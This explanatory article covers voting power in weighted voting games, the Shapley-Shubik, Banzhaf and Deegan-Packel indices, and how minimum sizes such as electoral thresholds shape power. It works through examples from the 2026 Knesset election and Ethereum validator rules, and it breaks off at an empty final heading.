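# Minimum sizes in weighted voting: how electoral thresholds change who holds power

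## What are weighted voting, voting power and electoral thresholds?

In a weighted vote, participants have different numbers of votes, called their weights, and a proposal passes when the votes for it reach a required total. Shareholders vote this way, in proportion to their shares. So do the member states of some international bodies and, in effect, the parties in a parliament, if each party's members vote together. Since the 1940s, economists, mathematicians and political scientists have studied how far a participant's weight determines its influence over results, and have found that the two can differ greatly.

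Many weighted voting systems also set a minimum size for taking part. The best-known example is the electoral threshold, which requires a party to win some share of the vote, often 4 or 5 per cent, before it can have any seats in parliament. A minimum size changes the power of the parties it lets in as well as those it keeps out.

### Weight and power

The standard model is the weighted voting game, which consists of a set of players, a weight for each player, and a quota. A group of players is winning if its weights add up to at least the quota, and losing otherwise. In the basic model, each player must either support or oppose a proposal and cannot abstain. The game is usually written with the quota first and the weights after it, as in [51; 49, 49, 2].

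In a parliament of 100 seats that decides by simple majority, suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. No party can pass anything alone, but any two can pass anything together, since the two large parties have 98 seats and either of them has 51 with the small one. The party with 2 seats is therefore in the same position as the parties with 49, since each needs one partner and either will do. *Voting power*, an online introduction to the subject, uses the same figures for an imaginary America of three states, and each state has one third of the power on both of the most common measures.

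Many different sets of weights produce the same list of winning groups. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) gives the example of a council whose three members have 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes. Any two members can win together, so giving each member one vote and setting the quota at 2 would produce the same winning groups. A party can gain or lose many seats with no effect on its power, and then gain a lot of power from one more seat.

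A member can also have votes but no power. The Treaty of Rome gave the six founding members of the European Economic Community 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, with a quota of 12. Luxembourg's single vote could decide an outcome only if the other supporters of a proposal held exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because all the other weights were even. Luxembourg remained powerless in this sense from 1958 until 1973. After that, its power increased even though its share of the votes fell, as Herne and Nurmi (1993) note in *The Distribution of A Priori Voting Power in the EC Council*.

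### Measuring power

A player is pivotal for a group if the group loses without that player and wins once the player joins. A power index measures a player's voting power by how often the player is pivotal, and the main indices differ in how they count these cases.

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, were concerned that the mathematics of a voting system can hide a bias that its designers neither intended nor noticed. In their index, players join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, and in every order exactly one player, called pivotal, brings the total up to the quota. A player's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that player is pivotal, so the values for all players sum to 1. Politically, the order can represent enthusiasm for the proposal, with the keenest supporters joining first.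 The pivotal player is then the least keen of those whose votes the proposal needs, and so is well placed to ask for concessions.

The Banzhaf index does not depend on the order in which players join a group. Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it independently in 1965. In a game with n players, the players other than a given player can form 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups. That player's absolute Banzhaf index is the share of these groups for which the player is pivotal, with all groups treated as equally likely. The players' absolute values seldom sum to 1. Dividing each by their total gives the normalised Banzhaf index, which is the version to compare with the Shapley-Shubik index.

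A small parliament in which the two indices differ is [51; 50, 49, 1], an example that Brodie (2011), in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, describes as famous. Call the parties A, B and C. Three parties can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Running total of seats | Pivotal party |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
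| C, A, B | 1, 51 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

Party A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C are pivotal in one each. Their Shapley-Shubik indices are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

To calculate the Banzhaf index, we consider the groups that A might join, which are nobody, B alone, C alone, and B and C together. A is pivotal for all of these except the empty group, because even B and C together have only 50 seats, one short of the quota. B is pivotal only when A is in favour and C is not, and C only when A is in favour and B is not. The absolute values are 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. They sum to 5/4, so the normalised values are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

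The two indices differ only because of the group made up of B and C. It counts once in the Banzhaf index, like any other group, but twice in the Shapley-Shubik index, because B and C can arrive before A in two orders. In general, when a player is pivotal for a group of s others in a game of n players, that group adds s!(n − s − 1)!/n! to the player's Shapley-Shubik index. This is largest for very small and very large groups. With five players, it is 1/5 when the player joins nobody or joins all the others, and only 1/30 when the player joins two. Both indices give B, with 49 seats, the same power as C, with 1.

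The two indices often give similar results. In Napel's example of five players with weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 and a quota of 51, the largest player has 45 per cent of the power by Shapley-Shubik and 44 per cent by Banzhaf. In any weighted voting game, both indices also rank the players in the same order, and neither gives a player less power than one with a smaller weight.

The two indices describe different kinds of power. The political scientist Dan Felsenthal and the mathematician Moshé Machover distinguish I-power, which is influence over whether a proposal passes, from P-power, which is a player's expected share of a prize such as budget money. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), a study of voting in the EU Council, matches the Banzhaf index to I-power and the Shapley-Shubik index to P-power. If every player is equally likely to vote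 yes or no, independently of the others, a player's chance of getting the outcome it voted for is one half plus half of its absolute Banzhaf index. That chance is 7/8 for party A above and 5/8 for each of B and C. Napel warns that the index loses its meaning as a probability when it is normalised, so the normalised figures are useful for little beyond comparing players.

The Deegan-Packel index counts only winning groups that would lose if any member left, treats these groups as equally likely, and divides the credit for each equally among its members. In the parliament of 50, 49 and 1, these groups are A with B and A with C, which gives A 1/2 and the other two parties 1/4 each.

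All of these measures use only the rules and the weights. Herne and Nurmi point out that this leaves out who controls the agenda, which parties have similar preferences, and which coalitions are likely in practice. An index is therefore a poor guide to how a particular vote will go. Napel argues for using one anyway because it isolates the effect of the rules, so one can see who gains and who loses when the rules change.

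The results depend heavily on who counts as a separate player. When the Conservatives and the Christian Democrats in the European Parliament joined forces in the spring of 1992, the Independents kept their 13 seats and the quota stayed the same, but Herne and Nurmi calculate that the Independents could no longer change the outcome of any vote under simple majority.

### From votes to seats

In a parliament the weights are seats, and an election decides which parties win seats and how many. Under proportional representation, parties usually put forward lists of candidates and receive seats roughly in proportion to their votes. In Germany, each voter has one vote for a local candidate and a second for a party list, and the second vote determines how many seats each party gets. According to the Bundeswahlleiterin, the federal returning officer, parties with less than 5 per cent of the second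 votes normally drop out of the calculation, and the remaining parties share the seats in proportion to their second votes.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional matters, calls a minimum of this kind, set by law, a legal threshold in its *Comparative Report on thresholds and other features of electoral systems*. Its later *Report on Thresholds and Other Features of Electoral Systems* (2010) found that legal thresholds then ranged from 0.67 per cent in the Netherlands to 10 per cent in Turkey, with most around 4 or 5 per cent. The usual justification is that a parliament with fewer parties can form a government more easily. Some countries, such as Spain, apply the minimum within each constituency, which is easier for regional parties to meet than a national one.

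A party that just clears a legal threshold can win many more seats than one that just misses it. German law has long exempted parties that win at least three constituencies from its 5 per cent rule. In 1994 the PDS, the successor to East Germany's ruling party, won only 4.4 per cent of the vote but enough constituencies to qualify, and received 30 seats. In 2002 it won 4 per cent and two constituencies, and received only those two seats. Parliament removed the exception in 2023. In July 2024 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the 5 per cent rule as it then stood violated the constitution, and it restored the exception until parliament amends the law.

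Even without a legal threshold, some parties would win no seats, because seats cannot be divided. If a whole country votes as one constituency for a 100-seat house, each seat corresponds to about 1 per cent of the vote, and a party with 0.1 per cent gets none. This is the natural threshold. The Netherlands comes close to having only this one. To enter its 150-seat lower house, a list needs enough votes for one full seat, or 1/150 of the valid votes. The Dutch Electoral Council's *Data-analyse* (2026) puts the total at 10,571,990 for the October 2025 election, so a list needed 70,480 votes. According to *Kiesdrempel*, a Dutch government briefing note, the threshold was 1 per cent when the house had 100 members and fell to 0.67 per cent when it grew to 150 in 1956.

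The natural threshold is only roughly one full seat's worth of votes. Dutch law requires a list to win that many votes to enter the lower house, which is why the Venice Commission could list 0.67 per cent as a legal threshold. Without such a clause, a list with fewer votes can sometimes win a seat left over after the first round of allocation. This happened twice in the 2019 Dutch provincial elections and twelve times in that year's regional water board elections, where the clause did not apply.

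A list is certain to win a seat if it has more than 1/(N + 1) of the votes, where N is the number of seats to fill. With four seats, this level is 20 per cent, because at most four lists can each have more than that. A list with 19.6 per cent may miss out if four others have 20.1 per cent each. With 100 seats, the level falls to just under 1 per cent.

The vote share that guarantees a list a seat depends on the number of seats in the constituency, which may be far smaller than the number in the whole house. Spain's lower house has 350 seats, but the Venice Commission counts 52 constituencies, with fewer than seven seats each on average. In a constituency of average size, a list needs about 13 per cent of the vote to be certain of a seat, although the legal threshold is only 3 per cent.

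### Quota, electoral threshold and minimum size

The quota is the number of votes a group needs to pass a decision, and the electoral threshold is the share of votes a list needs to enter the house. In the Dutch lower house, a simple majority is 76 of the 150 seats, and this quota applies whenever members vote. The electoral threshold is 0.67 per cent of citizens' votes and applies once per election. Raising it can remove parties from the house but leaves the quota at 76, while raising the quota makes decisions harder to pass without changing the membership. However, much of the theory uses "threshold" for the quota, as Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) do in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, and writers on elections often use "quota" for the number of votes that earns one seat.

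An electoral threshold is one example of a minimum size. Gafni and colleagues also mention that a regulator may forbid ventures below a certain size, or that a venture may be unable to operate if it is too small. In every case the minimum size has two effects on the game.

The most obvious effect of a threshold is to exclude players below it. In a parliament, the remaining parties take over the seats that the excluded parties would have had. Suppose four parties win 46, 40, 10 and 4 per cent of the vote in a house of 100 seats. If seats are exactly proportional to votes, the parties on 40 and 10 per cent together have 50 seats, one short of a majority. A 5 per cent threshold removes the smallest party, and the other three then receive 48, 42 and 10 seats. With the same votes, the parties on 40 and 10 per cent now have 52 seats and can pass a bill without the largest party.

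A party is indivisible if it passes the electoral threshold but is too small to split into two parties that both pass it. Under a 5 per cent threshold, a party on 12 per cent could divide into two parties of 6 per cent and keep all its seats, if its voters went along. A party on 8 per cent could not, since at least one of the two parts would fall below the threshold. Splitting can change a party's power because power is not proportional to weight, so the two halves may together have more or less power than the whole party had. Raising the threshold leaves more parties unable to split.

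## Which players count as small once there is a minimum size?

### The 2s rule

Gafni and colleagues classify players by whether they can split. With a minimum size of s, a player is small if its weight is at least s but less than 2s, and big if its weight is 2s or more.

The boundary is at 2s because a player that splits in two needs a weight of at least s for each part. A player of weight w can split into at most w/s players, rounded down. With a minimum of 4 seats, for example, a party with 19 seats could split into four parties but not five.

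A player is small if it cannot split into parts that each meet the minimum size. A small player can still hold most of the power. Take three players with weights 5, 3 and 3 and a minimum size of 3. None of them can split, so all three are small. If the quota is 6, any two of them win together, and each has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3. If the quota is 8, the two players with weight 3 cannot win without the player with weight 5, whose index rises to 2/3 while theirs fall to 1/6 each.

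Gafni and colleagues work mostly with the simplest case, s = 1. Weights are whole numbers, every small player has one vote, and every player with two or more votes is big. The weights of the big players, the number of small players and the quota fully describe such a game. The small players are interchangeable, so they have the same power on any of the indices, which makes the mathematics much easier.

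The case s = 1 also covers games with a larger minimum s if every weight and the quota are multiples of s, because we can divide them all by s and the same groups still win. For example, with a minimum of 3, weights of 12, 6, 3 and 3 and a quota of 15 become weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 and a quota of 5. Actual weights and quotas seldom meet this condition. A majority in Israel's parliament, the Knesset, is 61 of its 120 seats, and 61 is prime, so it is not a multiple of any minimum from 2 to 60.

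When the numbers do not divide evenly, small players can have different weights, and a description of the game has to list them. Gafni and colleagues give the example of players with 8, 7, 5 and 3 votes, a quota of 10 and a minimum size of 3. The players with 8 and 7 votes are big, and those with 5 and 3 are small. Every pair of players reaches the quota except the two small ones, who have only 8 votes together. Each big player has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3, and each small player has 1/6 despite their different weights. The big players together have about 67 per cent of the power and 65 per cent of the votes. Gafni and colleagues also ran a computer search over games with minimum sizes from 2 to 11 to see how far these two shares can diverge.

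### Raising the minimum size

Suppose seven players have weights of 12, 9, 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1. Their classification under three different minimum sizes is as follows:

| Weight | s = 1 | s = 3 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | big | big | big |
| 9 | big | big | small |
| 7 | big | big | small |
| 5 | big | small | small |
| 4 | big | small | excluded |
| 2 | big | excluded | excluded |
| 1 | small | excluded | excluded |

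A player of weight w is big when the minimum size s is at most w/2, small when s is above w/2 but at most w, and excluded when s is above w. In this table, the player with weight 4 goes through all three stages although its weight stays the same.

The group of big players therefore changes with s. They have 39 of the 40 votes when s = 1, 28 of the remaining 37 when s = 3, and 12 of the remaining 33 when s = 5. The same result about the power of big players may therefore concern quite different players at different minimum sizes.

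The small players are also no longer alike. When s = 5, they have weights of 5, 7 and 9. All small players weigh at least s and less than 2s, so none can have twice the weight of another. Their power can still differ by a factor of four, as the example with weights 5, 3 and 3 showed.

A higher minimum also leaves players fewer ways to split. Counting staying whole as one option and ignoring the order of the parts, the player on 12 has 77 options when s = 1 and nine when s = 3. When s = 5, it can only stay whole, split into 6 and 6, or split into 7 and 5.

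Splitting into single votes is especially useful to a big player when s = 1. If it is the only big player, the split makes all the players identical. They then have equal power, so the pieces' combined share of power equals their share of the votes. With a higher minimum, a split usually can't make all the players identical, because the pieces and the other small players can have different weights.

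Excluded players can sometimes get back in by merging. When s = 3, the players with weights 2 and 1 could merge into a small player with weight 3. When s = 5, the players with weights 4 and 1 could merge to reach the minimum.

The table keeps each player's weight the same when other players drop out. In a parliament, the remaining parties gain seats, so it is harder to say how many seats the minimum size corresponds to.

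### The Knesset elected in October 2026

Israel elects the Knesset in a single nationwide constituency, and a list needs 3.25 per cent of the valid votes to win seats. Gafni and colleagues treat this as a minimum of 3 seats, so a party with 3, 4 or 5 seats counts as small. They are considering the period before an election, when a party has no reason to split if polls suggest that one of the parts would win fewer than 3 seats.

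The figure of 3 seats looks too low. In a house of 120, 3.25 per cent of the seats is 3.9, and 3.25 per cent of the vote is worth slightly more than that because votes for lists below the threshold are excluded when seats are allocated. In the election of 27 October 2026, the eleven lists that won seats had 94.6 per cent of the valid votes, so each seat represented about 0.79 per cent of the vote and 3.25 per cent was worth about 4.1 seats. In 2022, the smallest list to enter the Knesset won four seats with 3.69 per cent. A list that only just passed could conceivably get three, since the allocation method slightly favours larger lists, but four is the better estimate.

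The choice between 3 and 4 seats changes the result considerably. Israel National News' *Final election results released* (2026) gives the Central Elections Committee's distribution of seats. The committee approved the same figures on 4 November, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ЦИК Израиля утвердил результаты выборов в Кнессет 26-го созыва* (2026). The table sorts the lists by a minimum of 3 seats, a minimum of 4 seats, and the threshold itself. When sorted by the threshold, a list is big if it has at least 6.5 per cent of the vote, twice the threshold of 3.25 per cent.

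| List | Seats | Vote (%) | Minimum 3 seats | Minimum 4 seats | Minimum 3.25% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likud | 27 | 20.51 | big | big | big |
| Yashar | 21 | 16.05 | big | big | big |
| Together | 12 | 9.35 | big | big | big |
| Joint List | 11 | 8.80 | big | big | big |
| Democrats | 8 | 6.44 | big | big | small |
| Ra'am | 8 | 5.93 | big | big | small |
| Yisrael Beytenu | 7 | 5.93 | big | small | small |
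| Otzma Yehudit | 7 | 5.74 | big | small | small |
| United Torah Judaism | 7 | 5.49 | big | small | small |
| Shas | 6 | 5.26 | big | small | small |
| Religious Zionist Party–Zehut | 6 | 5.11 | big | small | small |

With a minimum of 3 seats, no list is small. With a minimum of 4, five lists are small, and together they hold 33 seats. If size is measured in votes, seven lists are small, and together they hold 49 seats.

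The test on votes is the right one for a party deciding whether to split before an election, because the law sets the threshold in votes. The two tests give different results for the Democrats, whose eight seats would make two parties of four. Two lists would have needed about 370,000 votes to pass the threshold, and the Democrats had about 3,400 fewer, so even an equal split of their voters would have left both halves outside the Knesset. Ra'am and Yisrael Beytenu won the same share of the vote to two decimal places, and neither could have split, but the test on seats puts them in different classes because Ra'am got one seat more.

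Parties also have to decide before they know their size. Lists were due on 8 September, seven weeks before the vote. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026* (2026), most television polls gave Likud significantly fewer seats than it won and overestimated some of its allies, such as Shas and Otzma Yehudit. A party that expects about 6.5 per cent of the vote cannot be sure whether it will count as small or big.

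The 2s rule also assumes that a party can divide its voters as it likes. Several lists in the Knesset are alliances, which would probably split along party lines. The Joint List consists of three parties, Hadash, Ta'al and Balad, according to Israelinfo's *Объявлены окончательные итоги выборов в Кнессет 26 созыва* (2026). It won 8.80 per cent, enough for two lists, so it is big under the rule. But its three members could not all have entered the Knesset separately with the same votes, because three lists would need 9.75 per cent. The Religious Zionist Party and Zehut ran together and won 5.11 per cent. Their joint list is small, since at least one of the two would have missed the threshold on its own.

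### Firms, mining pools and validators

Outside politics, the minimum size often comes from costs. Gafni and colleagues mention small websites that join together in one service to compete with a much larger site. Each website's weight is its number of users, and the quota could be the number of users a service needs to be a serious rival. A website with too few users to cover its running costs is below the minimum size, and may be able to take part only by merging.

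Large companies sometimes do the opposite and present themselves as several smaller ones. Gafni and colleagues give flight search engines and web hosting services as examples, and note that a company may do this even though each brand needs its own advertising and upkeep. These costs imply a minimum size for a brand, and a company with fewer than twice that many customers cannot afford a second one. But this kind of minimum is only an estimate and changes with the price of advertising, so the boundary between small and big is vague.

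Bitcoin mining has no formal minimum either. Miners use computing power to compete for a reward, which goes to whoever adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's record. The network adds a block about every ten minutes, and a miner's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the total computing power. A miner with a millionth of the total would win about once in 19 years. Most small miners therefore join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards, giving each member a small but regular income. A small miner can still work alone, so the minimum size in practice depends on how long it can wait to be paid. The quota is clearer, since a group with more than half of the computing power can control which transactions enter the record.

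Ethereum, another blockchain network, has an exact minimum. Its validators deposit ether (ETH), the network's currency, and vote on which blocks to accept. A block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the deposits support it. A validator needs a deposit of at least 32 ETH, and until 2025 no more than 32 ETH counted. *EIP-7251*, the proposal that changed this cap, explains that an owner needed 64 ETH to run two validators, so someone with 40 ETH could use only 32. An owner with 3,200 ETH had to run 100 validators to use it all. In October 2023 the network had more than 830,000 validators, many of which the proposal calls "redundant" because one owner controlled several under separate keys.

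These rules made Ethereum an example of the case s = 1. Every validator had a weight of 32 ETH, which we can count as one vote. There were no big validators, because the rules made big owners split their ETH among as many validators as possible. Ethereum's developers originally wanted equal weights because they planned to use small committees of validators. Each committee needed an honest majority, and a very heavy validator could have had too much influence over its committee. The developers later dropped that plan, so the cap lost its purpose.

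EIP-7251, which Ethereum adopted in its 2025 Pectra upgrade, kept the minimum of 32 ETH and raised the cap to 2,048 ETH. node.monster's *Ethereum's Validator Paradigm Shift* describes this as a move from unit-based to balance-based staking. A validator with less than 64 ETH is now small and one with 64 or more is big. Small validators can also have different weights, since an owner with 40 ETH can stake all of it. An owner with 2,048 ETH can run from one to 64 validators.

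Merging has little effect on an owner's chance of being selected to propose a block, because that chance already depended on the size of the deposit. Sixty-four validators with 32 ETH each together have about the same chance as one with 2,048 ETH. The main reason to merge is that fewer validators need fewer machines and send fewer messages. According to the proposal, however, merging can increase an owner's risk. The initial penalty for a validator that broke certain rules was 1/32 of its counted deposit, so a large validator stood to lose more at once. The proposal's drafters discussed removing this penalty to encourage owners to merge.

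### When several players have one owner

The 2s rule treats the parts of a divided player as separate players, but they may still act as one. For example, Ethereum's redundant validators, which have the same owner, may run on the same machine and can be expected to vote the same way. Finality requires two-thirds of the deposits, so anyone who controls more than a third can prevent it, whether with one validator or thousands.

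The same is true of influence in a parliament. In the parliament of 50, 49 and 1 seats, the largest party had a 7/8 chance of getting the outcome it voted for. If it divides into two parties of 25 that always vote alike, the same proposals pass and the chance is still 7/8. A Banzhaf index calculated for four independent parties would be wrong, because the two parties of 25 do not vote independently.

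Gafni and colleagues accept that splitting may not matter for influence, but argue that it does matter for P-power, a player's expected share of the rewards. In a parliament, these rewards could be money or regulation for the causes a party favours. They cite 1978 work by H. Peyton Young that treats a power index as a measure of how large a bribe a player could get for its vote. Two parties that agree on every law can still each ask for a ministry and threaten to leave the coalition.

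This argument depends on the parts bargaining separately. If everyone knows that two parties answer to the same leader, a coalition partner can gain both by satisfying that leader and has little reason to make separate concessions to each. The argument is stronger when others cannot tell who owns an identity, as often happens online, or when the parts have become independent.

The Together list, an alliance of Naftali Bennett's party (seven seats) and Yair Lapid's Yesh Atid (five), split within six weeks of the election to the new Knesset. On 2 December 2026, Bennett refused to support a minority government that relied on outside support from the Joint List. The next day, the other six members of his party began their own talks with Gadi Eisenkot's Yashar, and on 5 December they agreed to join it. *Split Completed* (Baruch, 2026) reports that this takes Yashar from 21 seats to 27, level with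 Likud, while Yesh Atid goes back to its old name and Bennett remains as his party's only member. The electoral threshold applies to lists in an election, so it did not prevent a one-member party from emerging afterwards. A list that cannot safely split before an election may be able to do so once its members have their seats.

The Jerusalem Post's *As MKs split from Naftali Bennett* reports that the six obtained two ministries on 3 December in return for giving up their demand for the finance ministry. By 6 December the terms had improved. Azulay, Freid and Ettinger (2026), in *תפקיד לכל פורש* ("A role for every defector"), report that three of the six will get the finance, health and transport ministries, and the other three will become a deputy minister and the chairs of two committees.

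The split changed influence as well as rewards, because the six stopped voting with Bennett. The parties outside Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc won 67 seats. Without Bennett's whole party they would have 60, one short of a majority, so the party could have denied them a majority by staying together. Without Bennett alone they have 66.

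## How far can power depart from weight?

In the parliament of 50, 49 and 1 seats, the smallest party has one sixth of the Shapley-Shubik power but only 1 per cent of the seats. A party's power-to-weight ratio is its share of the power divided by its share of the seats, so a ratio of 1 means that power matches weight. The ratio is nearly 17 for the party with one seat, 4/3 for the party with 50 and about 1/3 for the party with 49.

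The ratio of power to weight has no upper limit for a single player, but it does for the big players as a group, and the exact limit is known when the minimum size is 1.

### The ceiling on big players' power when s = 1

Gafni and colleagues proved that when s = 1, the big players' joint Shapley-Shubik power is at most twice their share of the votes, for any quota and any number of players. If the big players have B votes in total and there are m small players with one vote each, the big players' share is B/(m + B), so their joint power is at most 2B/(m + B).

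If the big players hold at least half of the votes, the theorem adds nothing, since no group can have more than all of the power. When the small players hold the majority, their joint power is at least (m − B)/(m + B), the gap between the two groups' shares of the votes. With 70 per cent of the votes against the big players' 30, for example, the small players have at least 40 per cent of the power, whatever the quota.

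The ceiling on the ratio of power to weight cannot be lower than 2. Suppose one big player has k votes, k − 1 small players have one vote each, and the quota is k. The big player wins alone, and the others together are one vote short, so the big player has all of the power with slightly more than half of the votes. Its ratio is 2 − 1/k, which approaches 2 as k grows. In a house of 121 seats, a party with 61 seats facing 60 independents has a ratio of 1.98.

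In the other direction, the ratio of power to weight can be arbitrarily close to 0. If one big player has k votes, k small players have one vote each and the quota is 2k, then every player must agree, so all k + 1 players have the same power. With k = 99, the big player has half of the votes and 1 per cent of the power.

The difference between these two examples comes almost entirely from the quota. With one big player, the number of small players who join before it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to m. If the big player has k votes and the quota is q, it is pivotal when this number is between q − k and q − 1. It is pivotal at every position if the quota is k, but only when it joins last if the quota is 2k.

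### Why the ceiling is 2

Gafni and colleagues' proof follows one small player, whom we can call X, and considers who joins first. Suppose there are m small players, including X, and r big ones, so each of the m + r players is first with equal probability. If the quota is 1, X is pivotal only when it is first, so its power is 1/(m + r). If the quota q is higher, there are four cases:

- If X joins first, it is not pivotal, because one vote is not enough.
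- If a big player with at least q votes joins first, that player is pivotal and X is not.
- If a big player with a votes joins first, and a is less than q, X's chance of being pivotal equals its power in a smaller game without that player and with a quota of q − a.
- If another small player joins first, X's chance equals its power in a game with one small player fewer and a quota of q − 1.

X's power is the average of these chances over all m + r players.

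Suppose one big player has 2 votes, three small players have 1 vote each, and the quota is 3. Let X be one of the small players. If the big player joins first, the small players need one more vote, and X supplies it with probability 1/3. If either of the other two small players joins first, the remaining game has the big player, two small players and a quota of 2, and applying the rule again gives X a power of 1/6. X's power is therefore (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6)/4 = 1/6. The three small players together have half of the power, so the big player has the other half, which is 1.25 times its 2/5 share of the votes.

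The smaller games all have a lower quota, which allows a proof by induction. Gafni and colleagues assume that the small players' joint power is at least (m − B)/(m + B) in every game with a quota below q, and show that this then holds for q. They count a big player's votes only up to the quota, because extra votes make no difference. At a quota of 1, each big player counts as one vote, so the small players' joint power must be at least (m − r)/(m + r), and it is m/(m + r). For higher quotas, they put the assumed minimum for each smaller game into the average and show, in several pages of algebra, that the result is high enough.

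Gafni and colleagues also prove a limit for individual players, which gives a much shorter proof of the ceiling. Fix the order of all the other players, and insert a player with a votes at each of the n possible positions. The player is pivotal if the votes already cast total one of the a whole numbers from q − a to q − 1. Since every position has a different running total, this happens at no more than a of the n positions, so the player's index is at most a/n and the big players' joint index is at most B/n. Dividing by their share of the votes, B/(m + B), gives a ratio of at most (m + B)/n, which is the average number of votes per player. If the big players have fewer votes than the small ones, this average is below 2. If they have at least as many, they hold at least half of the votes, so the ratio is at most 2.

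The ceiling applies to the big players as a group, not to each one separately. Suppose three players have 97, 2 and 1 votes and the quota is 100. Each has a third of the power, so the player with 2 votes has a power-to-weight ratio of nearly 17. The two big players together have 99 per cent of the votes but only two thirds of the power. The ceiling stays the same however the big players divide their votes among themselves, so it also limits what they can gain as a group by splitting.

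### The Banzhaf and Deegan-Packel indices

With the Banzhaf index, the ratio of a player's power to its share of the votes has no upper limit. Gafni and colleagues consider one big player with 2k votes, k^1.5 small players with one vote each, and a quota of half the total. For k = 1,600, the big player has 3,200 votes, there are 64,000 small players and the quota is 33,600. The big player has 1/21 of the votes but virtually all of the normalised Banzhaf power, so its ratio is about 21. For k = 10,000 the ratio is about 51, and it keeps rising with k.

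The Shapley-Shubik index gives the big player in the first of these games 3,200/64,001 of the power, or 5.0 per cent, which is only 1.05 times its share of the weight. The two indices rest on different assumptions about how many small players are in favour. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, any number from 0 to 64,000 is equally likely. Under the Banzhaf index, each small player in effect tosses a coin, so the number in favour averages 32,000, with a standard deviation of about 126. The big player is pivotal if between 30,400 and 33,599 small players are in favour. Both limits are more than 12 standard deviations from the average, so the big player decides practically every vote and the small players practically none.

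The big player's Banzhaf index therefore depends on its weight compared with the square root of the number of small players. Among a million single votes, the number of yes votes has a standard deviation of 500. If the quota is half of the total, a block of 4,000 votes would decide more than 99.9 per cent of proposals, although it has only 0.4 per cent of the votes.

This result depends on the small players deciding independently. If instead they all favour a proposal with the same probability, and that probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, then any number of supporters is equally likely. The big player's chance of being pivotal then falls back to 5 per cent. Real voters are probably somewhere between these two cases, since they respond to the same news and arguments but not all in the same way.

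For the Deegan-Packel index, Gafni and colleagues prove that the big players' ratio is at most 3. The ratio can approach 2, as in the game with k votes against k − 1 single votes, but nobody seems to have found the exact upper limit. Their proof considers high and low quotas separately. When the quota is high, every winning group without a surplus member includes many small players, who receive most of the credit. A ratio above 3 would therefore require a quota of less than half the number of small players, but for quotas that low, the ratio is at most 2.

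One of their examples shows how oddly this index can behave. There are 1,000 players with 101 votes each, one player with 99 votes and 100 players with one vote each, and the quota is 101. Each player with 101 votes can win alone and has an index of 1/5,950. The player with 99 votes needs two of the small players to win, and there are 4,950 ways to choose them. Its index is about 28 per cent, more than 1,600 times that of a player with 101 votes. The quota is far below half of the total, so no parliament would work this way, but the example is a good reason not to rely on this index alone.

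### Larger minimum sizes

In a game with one player of weight k, k − 1 players of weight 1 and a quota of k, multiplying every weight and the quota by s doesn't change anyone's power. The ratio is still 2 − 1/k, so the worst case is at least as bad for a higher minimum size as for s = 1.

A higher minimum also allows games that are not scaled-up versions of others, and these might have a ratio above 2. Gafni and colleagues tested this in their computer search for every s from 2 to 11. The search covered all games in which the small players have fewer than 25 votes in total and the big players have fewer in total than the small players. The table gives the highest and lowest ratios for the big players' joint Shapley-Shubik power.

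| Minimum size s | Games | Highest ratio | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 161,737 | 1.89 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 90,141 | 1.86 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 46,262 | 1.84 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 23,386 | 1.87 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 12,691 | 1.89 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 8,075 | 1.81 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 5,310 | 1.81 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 2,642 | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1,021 | 1.47 | 0.68 |
| 11 | 231 | 1.39 | 0.68 |

The extreme games for s = 3 resemble those for s = 1. The highest ratio comes from a big player with 22 votes, eight small players with 3 votes each and a quota of 22. Seven small players have only 21 votes, so the big player is pivotal unless it joins last, and its power is 8/9. It has 22 of the 46 votes, so its ratio is 1.86. The lowest ratio comes from a big player with 23 votes, eight small players with 3 votes each and a quota of 47. The quota equals the total number of votes, so all nine players must agree. The big player's power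 is 1/9 and its ratio is 0.23.

For s = 5 and s = 6, a different kind of game reaches the maximum. When s = 6, the players have 12, 11 and 11 votes and the quota is 23. The player with 12 votes can win with either of the others, but those two cannot win together because they have only 22 votes. The largest player therefore has two thirds of the power with about a third of the votes. In general, weights of 2s, 2s − 1 and 2s − 1 with a quota of 4s − 1 give a ratio of 2 − 2/(3s).

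The same situation can arise in a 100-seat parliament that requires a two-thirds majority of 67 votes. If three parties have 34, 33 and 33 seats, the largest needs only one partner, and the other two cannot win without it. One extra seat gives it four times the power of either rival. With a minimum size of 17 seats, it is the only big player, and its ratio of power to weight is 1.96.

The highest ratios in the table fall from s = 7 onwards, but this is due more to the search than to larger minimum sizes. For s = 7, players with 14, 13 and 13 votes and a quota of 27 give a ratio of 1.90. The search did not include this game because its small players have 26 votes in total. At s = 11, the search has room for only two small players.

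None of the games in the search had a ratio above 2. Gafni and colleagues believe the ceiling of 2 holds for every minimum size, but they have not proved it for s above 1, and there seems to be no later proof. The counting argument above gives a cruder ceiling. The running total rises by at least s each time a player joins, so a player with w votes is pivotal in at most w/s positions, rounded up. For a big player, rounding up raises this number by less than half, so the big players' ratio is less than 1.5 times the average weight divided by s. If the big players hold less than half of the votes, the average weight is below 4s, because each small player has less than 2s. The ratio is therefore below 6, whatever the minimum size.

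### One large player and many tiny ones

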